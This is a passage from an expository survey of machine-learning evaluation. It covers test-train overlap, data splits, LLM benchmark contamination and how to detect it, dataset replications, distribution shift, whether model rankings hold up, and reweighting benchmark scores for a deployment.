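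### Questions that repeat the training set

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The creators of each set had split it at random into training and test questions, and no question appeared word for word in both. The researchers took 1,000 test questions from each set and looked for paraphrases among the training questions with similar answers. They found one for 27.5% to 33.6% of the test questions, depending on the set. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

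Many of the other test questions were new, but their answers also appeared in the training set. The table shows exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (searches Wikipedia) | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| T5-11B (answers from memory) | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
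| BART (answers from memory) | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

BART did no better overall than a program that only copies answers. These systems are long out of date, but an auditor can do the same breakdown for any system whose training data is known.

Repeated questions aren't necessarily a flaw in a test, since real users repeat popular questions too, but the test should repeat them about as often as users do. About 32% of the Natural Questions test set repeats a training question, 31% pairs a new question with an answer seen in training, and 36% has a new answer. If those shares were 5%, 25% and 70% in a planned deployment, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, Fusion-in-Decoder's expected accuracy would fall from 51% to about 40%, and T5-11B's from 37% to about 16%. Some of the accuracy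 gap between these groups reflects difficulty, because common answers such as countries are more likely to have appeared in training.

### Copying the nearest training example

Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, extended the copying idea to eleven datasets. They used a general-purpose program to turn each text into a vector, then gave each test item the label of its closest training example. They also trained a RoBERTa model and scored it separately on the items where the copied label was right and where it was wrong. The table shows five of the datasets.

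| Dataset | Random guessing | Copied label | RoBERTa | RoBERTa where the copied label is right | RoBERTa where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 26% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 69% |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 45% | 81% | 95% | 97% | 83% |
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 50% | 73% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| MultiNLI | 33% | 46% | 90% | 92% | 88% |
| WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning) | 50% | 52% | 78% | 78% | 79% |

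One AG News test item reports that the insurer Allianz will fight a court ruling on the World Trade Center attacks. Its nearest training example is another story about the same ruling. A deployed classifier has to sort stories about events that happened after its training, so an auditor should keep all stories about one event on the same side of the split.

A high copying score does not prove that a dataset has this problem. Copying also works well when the task is easy, and Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge that their most natural datasets were also their easiest. They read 100 items on which copying had failed and found that most had ambiguous or wrong labels, which would lower any system's score. The score also depends on the choice of vectors. With vectors from a model already trained on the task, copying reached 89% on MultiNLI, because that training had moved items that require the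 same kind of reasoning closer together.

### Choosing the split

How developers split a dataset determines in what ways the test data is new. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, examined the fixed split that researchers had used for nearly two decades to compare part-of-speech taggers, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They retrained six taggers on 20 random splits of the same newspaper text. Most of the published ranking held up, but the Stanford tagger, which beat the LAPOS tagger on the standard split, was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits. On a re-annotated version of the text, it was never significantly better and scored lower on 14 of the splits. Gorman and Bedrick recommend adding random splits when comparing systems.

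Accuracy was also slightly higher on the random splits. The researchers suspect this is because they shuffled individual sentences, which puts parts of the same article in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, one training article contains the word "asbestos" 15 times, while the test set contains it once.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argue that results on a random split reveal little about performance on new text. On seven tasks, they compared results from several kinds of split with results on new samples from similar sources, such as another news provider or a later year. For most tasks, they measured the share of a random guesser's errors that the system avoids. A system that is 90% accurate where guessing is 50% accurate scores 0.8. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples for all seven tasks. The score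 fell from 0.962 on the random split to 0.927 on the new sample for tagging, and from 0.808 to 0.450 for detecting swapped words.

The researchers also tried two deliberately hard splits, one testing on the longest sentences and the other on a cluster of items far from the rest. The mean squared difference from the result on new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for the length split and 0.011 for the cluster split. Even the cluster split gave scores that were too high on four of the seven tasks. The choice of test data could also reverse a ranking, as when removing one layer of the tagger lowered its score on random splits but raised it on the new sample.

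*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) found that, in the task of dividing words into meaningful parts, random splits predicted the ranking of models on new data more reliably than adversarial splits did. Its conclusion is limited to that task. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

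| Split | Best used to estimate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the same fixed test set as earlier papers | How a system compares with published ones | Luck, and tuning to that test set |
| Random: shuffled items, ideally several times | Accuracy on more text from the same source | New authors, documents and events |
| Grouped: each author or document on one side only | Accuracy on new authors or documents from that source | Change over time |
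| Time-based: older items for training, newer for testing | Accuracy in the next period | Later changes, and users from other places |
| Deliberately hard: unusual items for testing | How far accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs | How often such inputs occur |

A company that trains its own email classifier would usually want to test it on emails that were sent after the training emails and came from different customers. The customers don't need to be different if most future emails will come from existing customers.

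### When the training data is the web

A buyer of a general-purpose language model cannot choose which data is used for training and which is held out for testing. Test items can enter the training data as copies of the benchmark's files, in blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, or in question-and-answer collections that developers use for later training. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies of new benchmarks quickly spread across repositories and forums, and that even restricted benchmarks may enter the training data indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's output.

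If a share c of the test items was in the training data, and this exposure raises accuracy on them by g, the overall score is too high by

inflation = c × g

In the earlier email example, c was 30% and g was 10 points, so accuracy was inflated by 3 points. Most detection methods estimate only c, but a large c inflates accuracy very little if the model would have answered the items correctly anyway.

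To measure g, researchers plant test items in the training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalysed the Hubble models, whose developers had inserted benchmark items into the pretraining text a known number of times. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 point over a matching model trained without those items, which could be chance. Sixteen copies raised it by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested models trained on up to 316 copies of a mathematics test whose answers the model has to write out. Scores rose with the number of copies and model size, most sharply at around 100 copies.

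In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ruled out that the leaked items were simply easier. He wrote 2,048 new programming tasks with four options each, whose right answers depended on invented facts that nobody could work out. For each of two models and two programming languages, he trained one version on the facts for half the tasks and another on the facts for the other half, so he could compare accuracy on every task with and without exposure to its fact. Accuracy without exposure was about 25%, the level of chance, and exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain varied with the model and the language, so a buyer can't use these figures to correct another model's score.

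### Looking for traces of the test

The oldest detection method searches the training data for long runs of words from the test. It misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders can rarely use it because they lack the data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the Olmo 3 model's published post-training data for items with the same content as a test item but different wording. Training on such items also raised scores on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks, so removing the leaked items from the test would not remove all of the inflation. At realistic rates of contamination, the gain from reworded items was about as large as the gain from exact copies, or larger.

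An auditor who lacks the training data can search the web for the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports such a search for 513 questions from MMLU. The search flagged 13.8% of them because the results contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This shows that those questions are online, but not that any model trained on them.

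The same audit also hid part of each question, either one word or one wrong option, and asked six models to fill it in. This test flagged 72.5% of the questions, five times as many as the web search. That figure is probably far too high, because the audit assumed that a model without prior exposure would almost never find the missing word, but the rest of the sentence often makes it easy to guess. To correct for this, an auditor should run the same test on similar questions written after the model's training. The audit has other weaknesses, including an implausible accuracy of 29% for DeepSeek-R1 on the original questions. The method can also miss leaks, since a model may have memorized the answer to a question but not its exact wording.

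A third method rewords the questions and checks whether accuracy falls. In the MMLU audit, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 5 points on average but raised GPT-4o's by 9, so the new wording may have made some questions easier or harder. Singh's experiment shows that this method can also miss a leak. For one model, exposure added 10.7 points on the original tasks and 10.3 on paraphrases. An auditor who compared only the two versions would have found a difference of about 0.4 points and might have concluded that the model had not seen the tasks. Changing the structure of the tasks as well cut the gain to 5.6 points, so even a thorough rewrite would have revealed only about half the effect.

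Other methods measure the probability a model assigns to the exact text of a test item. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), modern models often assign such similar probabilities to seen and unseen text that these methods can't tell the two apart.

An auditor can also remove the suspect items and recalculate the score. *BenchChecker* (2026) does this for the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified. Scores fell by less than 10% in relative terms on tasks that take a developer under an hour, and by more than 20% on those that take one to four hours. Memorization may matter more on hard tasks, as the paper concludes, but scores could also have fallen because the removed tasks were easier than the remaining ones in the same group.

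### A rewritten school mathematics test

A more direct check is to write a new test that matches the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model, matching the number of steps in the originals. The final test, GSM1k, contains the 1,205 problems that remained after several checks and a selection to match the size of the answers.

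They then tested whether the new problems were as hard as the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, also scored about the same on both.

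Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. A score of 80% on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a small drop in one model could be due to chance, but a drop in almost every model of a family is harder to explain that way. Models with large drops could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but solved more than half of GSM1k.

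Memorised test items probably explain only part of the losses. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k text tended to lose more accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it. A small loss also doesn't show that a model never saw the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a loss, and the researchers doubt that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model but not the others. They think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. These results are dated, because school arithmetic no longer challenges leading models.

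### Tests made of dated items

Writing a matched test takes a lot of work, and the new test can leak too. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead collects problems from regular programming contests and records when each one appeared. An evaluator can then score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The first 511 problems came from May 2023 to May 2024. GPT-4o did much worse on those published after its stated cutoff in late 2023, which suggests that it had trained on some of the older ones.

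But the newer problems may have been harder. Jain and colleagues leave out the hardest problems and use the contest sites' difficulty ratings, which only partly solves this. *CurveShift* (2026) applies the date rule to 39 models and warns that the results also reflect changes in the mix of problems over time, since each model faces a different set. Recent models also have few eligible problems. With 60 problems and a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 13 points.

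Comparing two models can help separate the effect of harder problems from the effect of having seen problems in training. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 70% on problems published before its training cutoff to 52% on problems published after it. On the same problems, a model whose training ended much later falls from 75% to 66%. The second model's cutoff is not at that date, so its 9-point fall suggests that the later problems are harder. The other 9 points of the first model's 18-point fall are then an estimate of the effect of leaked problems. Zhang and Stadie made this comparison on LiveCodeBench and found that accuracy fell by 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at the model's own cutoff. They found no significant fall at the other dates they tested.

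They also showed that the simple comparison can mislead. They gave five leading models forecasting questions about events that happened after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because they knew more about the period just before those events. Adding more questions would not solve this, because researchers cannot tell recent knowledge from leaked answers using one model's scores alone. With suitable comparison models, they found a significant jump for only one leading model, GPT-5.5, at its December 2025 cutoff. The method could have missed smaller effects in the others.

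The opposite mistake is to treat a steady score as proof that nothing leaked. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer scored clearly lower after their training cutoffs, although their exposure to the originals had not changed. The rewriting may have stopped the models from recognising the problems. In Singh's experiment, most of the gain survived rewording, perhaps because each task included a code that the model had learned to link to the answer.

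### Private tests

An organisation can also keep its test secret, but outsiders then have to trust its description. Ganhotra gives the example of Expert-SWE, OpenAI's internal coding benchmark. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. This is less of a problem for buyers who write a private test from their own recent inputs, because they can read every item.

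A test also can't be kept completely secret, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer. Zhang, Da and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on such questions, but held back some finished GSM1k problems in case developers did. A buyer can do the same by dividing new items at random and sending only half to the first model. If a later model does better on that half than on the held-back half, the questions may have leaked. But the held-back half has to be fairly large. With 200 items in each half and accuracy around 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so the comparison would reveal only a serious leak.

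## Testing again on newly collected data

GSM1k used new problems to test whether models had seen the old ones. New items can also show whether a score holds for other items of the same kind or a slightly different kind. Researchers can repeat the dataset's original collection procedure, with the same source, instructions and kind of workers, or they can change only the source, for example from encyclopedia articles to product reviews. If scores fall when the procedure is repeated exactly, the old score may have been too high even for the dataset's own kind of item. If they fall only when the source changes, the old score was accurate for the original source but applied less widely than readers assumed.

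### Repeating the recipe

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that later studies followed, using two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had reused the same test images for almost ten years, so some of the progress might have been luck on those images. Recht and colleagues collected new images from the original sources, labelled them by the same instructions and retested existing models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

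They divided the fall into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − a) + (a − b) + (b − new score)

Here a is the model's true accuracy on items from the old collection process, and b is its true accuracy on items from the new one. The term (old score − a) is the adaptivity gap, the amount that repeated use of the test has added to the score. The term (a − b) is the effect of distribution shift. The term (b − new score) is sampling error, which is about one point at most with 10,000 images.

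One model's drop in accuracy can't separate overfitting to the test set from a shift in the data, but results from many models can. If repeated use of the test set had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new data, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, they lost less than older models did. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older type of classifier fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

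Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the replication had matched new images to old ones, which was by the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its class. With few workers per image, some doubtful images got a high share by luck and entered the new test. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 (plus or minus 1.5) points of the original 11.7-point drop. A lower score on a replicated test is therefore weak evidence against the old score until someone checks that the new items are as hard as the old ones.

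### Rebuilding SQuAD from four sources

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, ran both experiments on SQuAD. One repeated the original collection process with 48 new Wikipedia articles, drawn from the list SQuAD's creators had used. The other replaced Wikipedia with New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They kept the interface, instructions and time per task the same and raised workers' pay only to match inflation. The new passages were about as long as the old ones, and each new test had roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

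The team then ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new tests. For a human comparison, some of the researchers practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test. The table gives the results in F1 points, which measure word overlap with the reference answers.

| Source of the new passages | Average fall for models | Fall for people | Gain on the new test for each point gained on SQuAD |
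|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The Wikipedia row is the check for overfitting. After almost four years of competition on one test set, models lost only 1.5 points on new questions, probably because those questions were a little harder. Better models did lose slightly more than weaker ones, as they would with mild overfitting, but people lost as much as the best model, XLNet. Both fell 2.7 points from 95.1, and the people had never competed on the test.

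Training on the test items is different from reusing them to compare models. SQuAD's development set and its answers are public, and many teams had used it heavily to choose between versions of their models. Scores on it still closely matched scores on the hidden test set for all but three models, and those three had been trained on the development set.

Changing the source lowered models' scores much more. On Amazon reviews, models lost 17.4 points, while people lost 3.0, hardly more than on new Wikipedia passages. Miller and colleagues found that the type of answer, the difference in phrasing between question and passage, and the reasoning required explained little of the models' losses. For example, questions that needed world knowledge to match different wordings made up 8% of a SQuAD sample and about 20% of the Reddit and Amazon samples, yet reweighting SQuAD results by the reasoning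 required predicted virtually none of the fall. An auditor who compares only such features of two sets of texts can badly misjudge how much accuracy will fall from one to the other.

The experiment also leaves out much of what changes in deployment. Paid workers who had just read the answer still wrote the questions, and only the passages were new. The models date from 2016 to 2020, so the 17.4-point figure may not hold for current models.

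### A straight line between old and new scores

If one plots each model's old score against its new score, the points in both studies lie close to a straight line. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues give it as

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. The table applies this formula to four of their models.

| Model | Old test | New test | New score expected from the line | Distance from the line |
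|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | +0.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | +0.4 |

Researchers call a model's distance above the line its effective robustness, which is different from a small fall in accuracy. Suppose a model scores 75% on the old test and 68% on the new one. The line predicts 63% on the new test, so the model's effective robustness is 5 points. Another model scores 80% and 68.6%, exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is zero even though it does slightly better on the new data. If the new data resembles the deployment, a buyer should pick the model with the higher score on the new data. Effective robustness is more useful to developers, who want to know whether a training method does anything besides raise ordinary accuracy.

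A slope above 1 means that the gap narrows as models improve. When tested on Amazon reviews instead of SQuAD, a model that scored 77.2 on SQuAD lost 21.0 points, while BERT, which scored 92.7, lost 11.9. Subtracting the average loss of 17.4 points would have predicted either model's new score poorly.

A straight line fitted to percentage scores can't be right all the way to 100%. The published line for CIFAR-10 has a slope of 1.69 and predicts a new-test score of 96.3% for a model that scores 100% on the old test. Researchers therefore often convert both scores with the probit function, which spreads out the values near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. For the Amazon test, this raised R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, from 0.89 to 0.94.

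In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 models on image tasks to test how general the pattern is. R² was above 0.97 for eight of the ten pairs of tests in their main table, including a pair that used satellite photographs from different years. In their detailed tests, changing a model's settings, amount of training data or length of training almost always moved it along the line.

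*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is the largest such study for language. It compared over 350 models' SQuAD scores with their average scores on 15 other datasets, including trivia, medical articles and film plots. When the two scores were plotted against each other, models fully trained on SQuAD lay near one line whatever their architecture, and size made little difference. Two training methods designed to improve robustness didn't raise models above that line.

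Models that worked from a prompt, without any training on SQuAD, lay well above the trend line. The best fully trained model beat the best model given worked examples in its prompt by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two were about level on the other datasets. Effective robustness fell as the researchers trained GPT-style models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024.

The result is mildly encouraging for current systems, because most people now use language models through prompts. It is also a reason to discount a vendor's lead on a benchmark if the vendor trained its model on that benchmark's training set. The study can't show which difference between datasets lowered accuracy, because the 15 other datasets differ from SQuAD in their texts and in who wrote the questions and how.

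### Where the line breaks

In one medical dataset, where the task is to find tumours in images of tissue, models' scores on familiar hospitals barely predict their scores at a new one. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. The spread resembles that of the 100 copies of BERT that scored alike on MultiNLI but very differently on HANS.

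Models with higher benchmark accuracy can even do worse on other data. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of natural, correctly labelled images on which models with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy do worse. The researchers picked the images for this property, so the result shows only that such data exists. Among models built on CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, those with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy still did better on the set. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) also reports reversals on datasets that were not built to produce them.

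A single model can also deviate from the linear trend that all the others follow. XLNet had the highest SQuAD score, 95.1 points, and a variant called XLNet-123 scored 94.9. On Amazon reviews, the variant scored 85.7 and XLNet only 81.7. On New York Times articles, XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points, and its share of exactly correct answers fell by about 40 percentage points. Miller and colleagues tested whether unusual characters in the text caused the drop, but it remained after they replaced those characters.

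Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Three of them involve text or code:

- **Online comments:** the system detects toxic comments, and the test looks for the demographic group on which it does worst.
- **Product reviews:** the system predicts ratings for reviews by customers who are absent from the training data.
- **Code completion:** the system completes code from unfamiliar projects.

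Scores on the shifted data were substantially lower for all ten WILDS datasets, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. But a large drop was one of the conditions for including a dataset, so WILDS can't show how often a change of data lowers scores. An appendix describes datasets that the researchers left out because scores hardly changed, including Amazon reviews from different product categories and periods, and Yelp reviews from different users and periods. WILDS does show that the same kind of change, such as new reviewers, can lower scores on one site and not on another.

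### Visible and hidden cases for current agents

The evidence so far comes from older systems. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, as agents on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, recruited experts to write the tasks. An agent could develop its solution using provided cases, and a separate program then scored the solution on hidden ones. For 21 tasks, the researchers could apply the same scoring rule to both sets of cases.

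Scores on the provided cases were higher by 17.6 points on average, but the gap varied enormously.

| Relation between provided and hidden cases | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way (nine tasks) | 10.6 points |
| Provided cases came with their answers | 20.9 points |
| Hidden cases differed by design | 23.8 points |
| The same group without two tasks on new machines or regions | 9.0 points |

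On five of the nine tasks with similar cases, the gap was at most 3.1 points. The other four must have averaged about 20 points or more, so similar cases did not guarantee a small gap. Some of those four were software tasks, where a rare failure can ruin a solution. Across all the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

In one of the two extreme tasks, agents had to write a program that detects worn bearings on machines it has no data from. In the other, the program had to fill cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions. Scores on the provided cases overstated hidden scores by 67 to 70 points. Every bearing program scored perfectly on the provided data, so agents could not use those scores to choose between their own attempts. Agents predicted hidden scores of 75% to 82% but got 24% to 33%.

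Agents tuned their solutions to the provided cases, so those cases are not a held-out test, and the gaps combine overfitting with distribution shift. The five tasks with small gaps suggest that tuning to visible cases need not lead to a large drop in score when new cases resemble them. The 9.0-point average suggests that deliberately making the new cases different need not cause a large drop either, unless the solution depends on whatever has changed. When Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told them to validate each change on the provided cases, hidden scores were no better than with a neutral instruction.

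Mercor's reviewers rejected tasks that leading agents already did well, so the figures don't describe ordinary engineering work.

### Whether rankings survive

Although the scores on OWE-Bench's provided cases were too high, they ranked the 14 models in almost the same order as the hidden cases did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, enough to move it from eighth place to fifth.

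The main defence of benchmarks is that their rankings of methods stay stable even when scores change. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks, but researchers who only want to know which method is better do not need scores to carry over to other datasets. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers current benchmarks broken but fixable.

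The strongest evidence comes from images. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, used captioned web images to build a new dataset with ImageNet's classes, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on it. They attribute the drop to ImageNet's makers choosing pictures by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka review several such datasets and find that accuracy falls sharply but the ranking of models stays stable.

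For a more extreme contrast, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset as large as ImageNet but with 1,000 unrelated classes, using noisy web images that no person had labelled. They trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets.

Salaudeen and Hardt's result supports a claim about model designs, because they retrained every model on the new data. A company that buys a finished model does not retrain it. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending their result to benchmarks used to measure a model's capabilities.

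For finished language models, rankings agree much less. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked 76% of pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks for similar skills, at 0.54 for language understanding and 0.55 for mathematics.

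Unequal preparation seems to be a large part of the reason. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers increasingly use their knowledge of evaluation tasks when they train models. This is legitimate, unlike training on the test items, but a worse model can rank higher because it was trained more for the task. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it, average tau rose to 0.76, which means the rankings agreed on 88% of pairs.

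Equal preparation might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a contest with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always do better by changing its own strategy. If models are tuned equally before the test, then under mild conditions the contest has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data should therefore compare the candidates after fine-tuning. One that will use a model without fine-tuning needs a ranking of the models as delivered, and those rankings agree less from one benchmark to the next. Averaging many benchmarks does not fully solve the problem, because, as Hardt notes, adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the leading models.

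Other evidence is more favourable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates a model's remaining benchmark scores from five known ones, with a median error of 3.9 points. The completed scores correctly ranked 88% of model pairs that were at least two points apart, and 92% of those at least five points apart. But leaving out close pairs makes ranking easier, and the method relies on other models' scores on the target benchmark, which a company would not have for its own inbox.

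Benchmarks can also agree because larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" that standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Two benchmarks may therefore agree that a large model beats a small one, which is little use to a buyer, and still disagree about two large ones.

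Few studies compare how models rank on a benchmark with how they rank on real events. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company, does so for 12 models. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and accuracy in forecasting real changes was 0.92, and the model with the higher benchmark score was also the better forecaster in 89% of the 66 pairs. However, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and the evidence that the models differed at all in how well they forecast the real changes was fairly weak (p = 0.07).

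### When a ranking is enough

A ranking can settle which model to use if the company will use one of them in any case. It can't settle whether to use a model at all. Suppose a correct automatic reply to a customer saves 4 minutes of staff time and a wrong one costs 20. With accuracy p, the average saving per email is

4p − 20(1 − p) = 24p − 20 minutes

The break-even accuracy is 83.3%.

| | Benchmark accuracy | Expected saving per email | Accuracy on the company's emails | Actual saving per email |
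|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 2.1 minutes | 81% | −0.6 minutes |
| Model B | 88% | 1.1 minutes | 78% | −1.3 minutes |

The benchmark ranks the two models correctly, but a company that relied on its scores would lose time with either one. The same problem arises whenever a decision depends on a model's actual accuracy, not just its rank. For example, a company may need to know how many staff to keep for corrections, whether errors stay below a legal limit, or whether the model beats a current process that nobody has run on the benchmark.

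Judges can rank systems in nearly the same order but disagree about how high they should score. *K-Bench* (2026) had three language models grade 1,602 attempts at real scientific requests. They ranked the nine models being tested almost identically, with an agreement score of 0.955 out of 1. But two judges scored two models above 8 on the grading scale, while the third scored none that high.

The lead also has to be larger than chance would likely produce. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ranks 39 models. On question answering, only two of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models (5.3%) had confidence intervals that did not overlap, and 16 models were statistically tied for first place. Requiring separate intervals is a strict standard, but a buyer would still be wrong to treat the top model as the clear winner. On *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which has 899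 questions, differences of less than about 2 points are too small to tell models apart.

A ranking is most trustworthy when the lead is large, the models had similar preparation for the test, and several benchmarks close to the intended use agree. Adversarial tests are a poor basis for ranking because the order can depend on which model they targeted. If the stakes are high or the lead is small, the company can run the leading candidates on the same sample of its own inputs. For example, if model A alone is right on 9% of 400 emails and model B alone is right on 6%, A leads by 3 points. The margin of error is 3.8 points, so B could still be better. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 640 emails, and price or speed may matter more when the difference is that small.

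## Measuring performance in the deployment itself

A company that has chosen a model still has to estimate how often the model will succeed with the company's own users. The cheapest method is to recalculate a benchmark score for the company's mix of inputs. Labelling real inputs gives better evidence, and a trial with users gives the most direct evidence, but each method costs more than the one before.

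### Reweighting a benchmark score

Suppose a model answers 95% of a benchmark's short requests correctly and 75% of its long ones. Short requests make up 70% of the benchmark, so the overall score is 89%. If only 20% of the company's own requests are short, the expected accuracy is 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 75%, or 79%. For any number of types, the formula is

expected accuracy = Σ wₖAₖ

where wₖ is the share of real inputs that are of type k, and Aₖ is the model's accuracy on benchmark items of that type.

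The company can estimate the shares by sorting a sample of real requests by type, without working out the right answers. With 400 requests, the 80% share of long ones has a margin of error of 3.9 points, which changes the forecast by only 0.8 points. The measured accuracies add more uncertainty. If the benchmark has 700 short requests and 300 long ones, the 89% benchmark accuracy has a margin of 1.9 points, but the 79% forecast has a margin of 3.9 points because it depends mostly on the 300 long requests.

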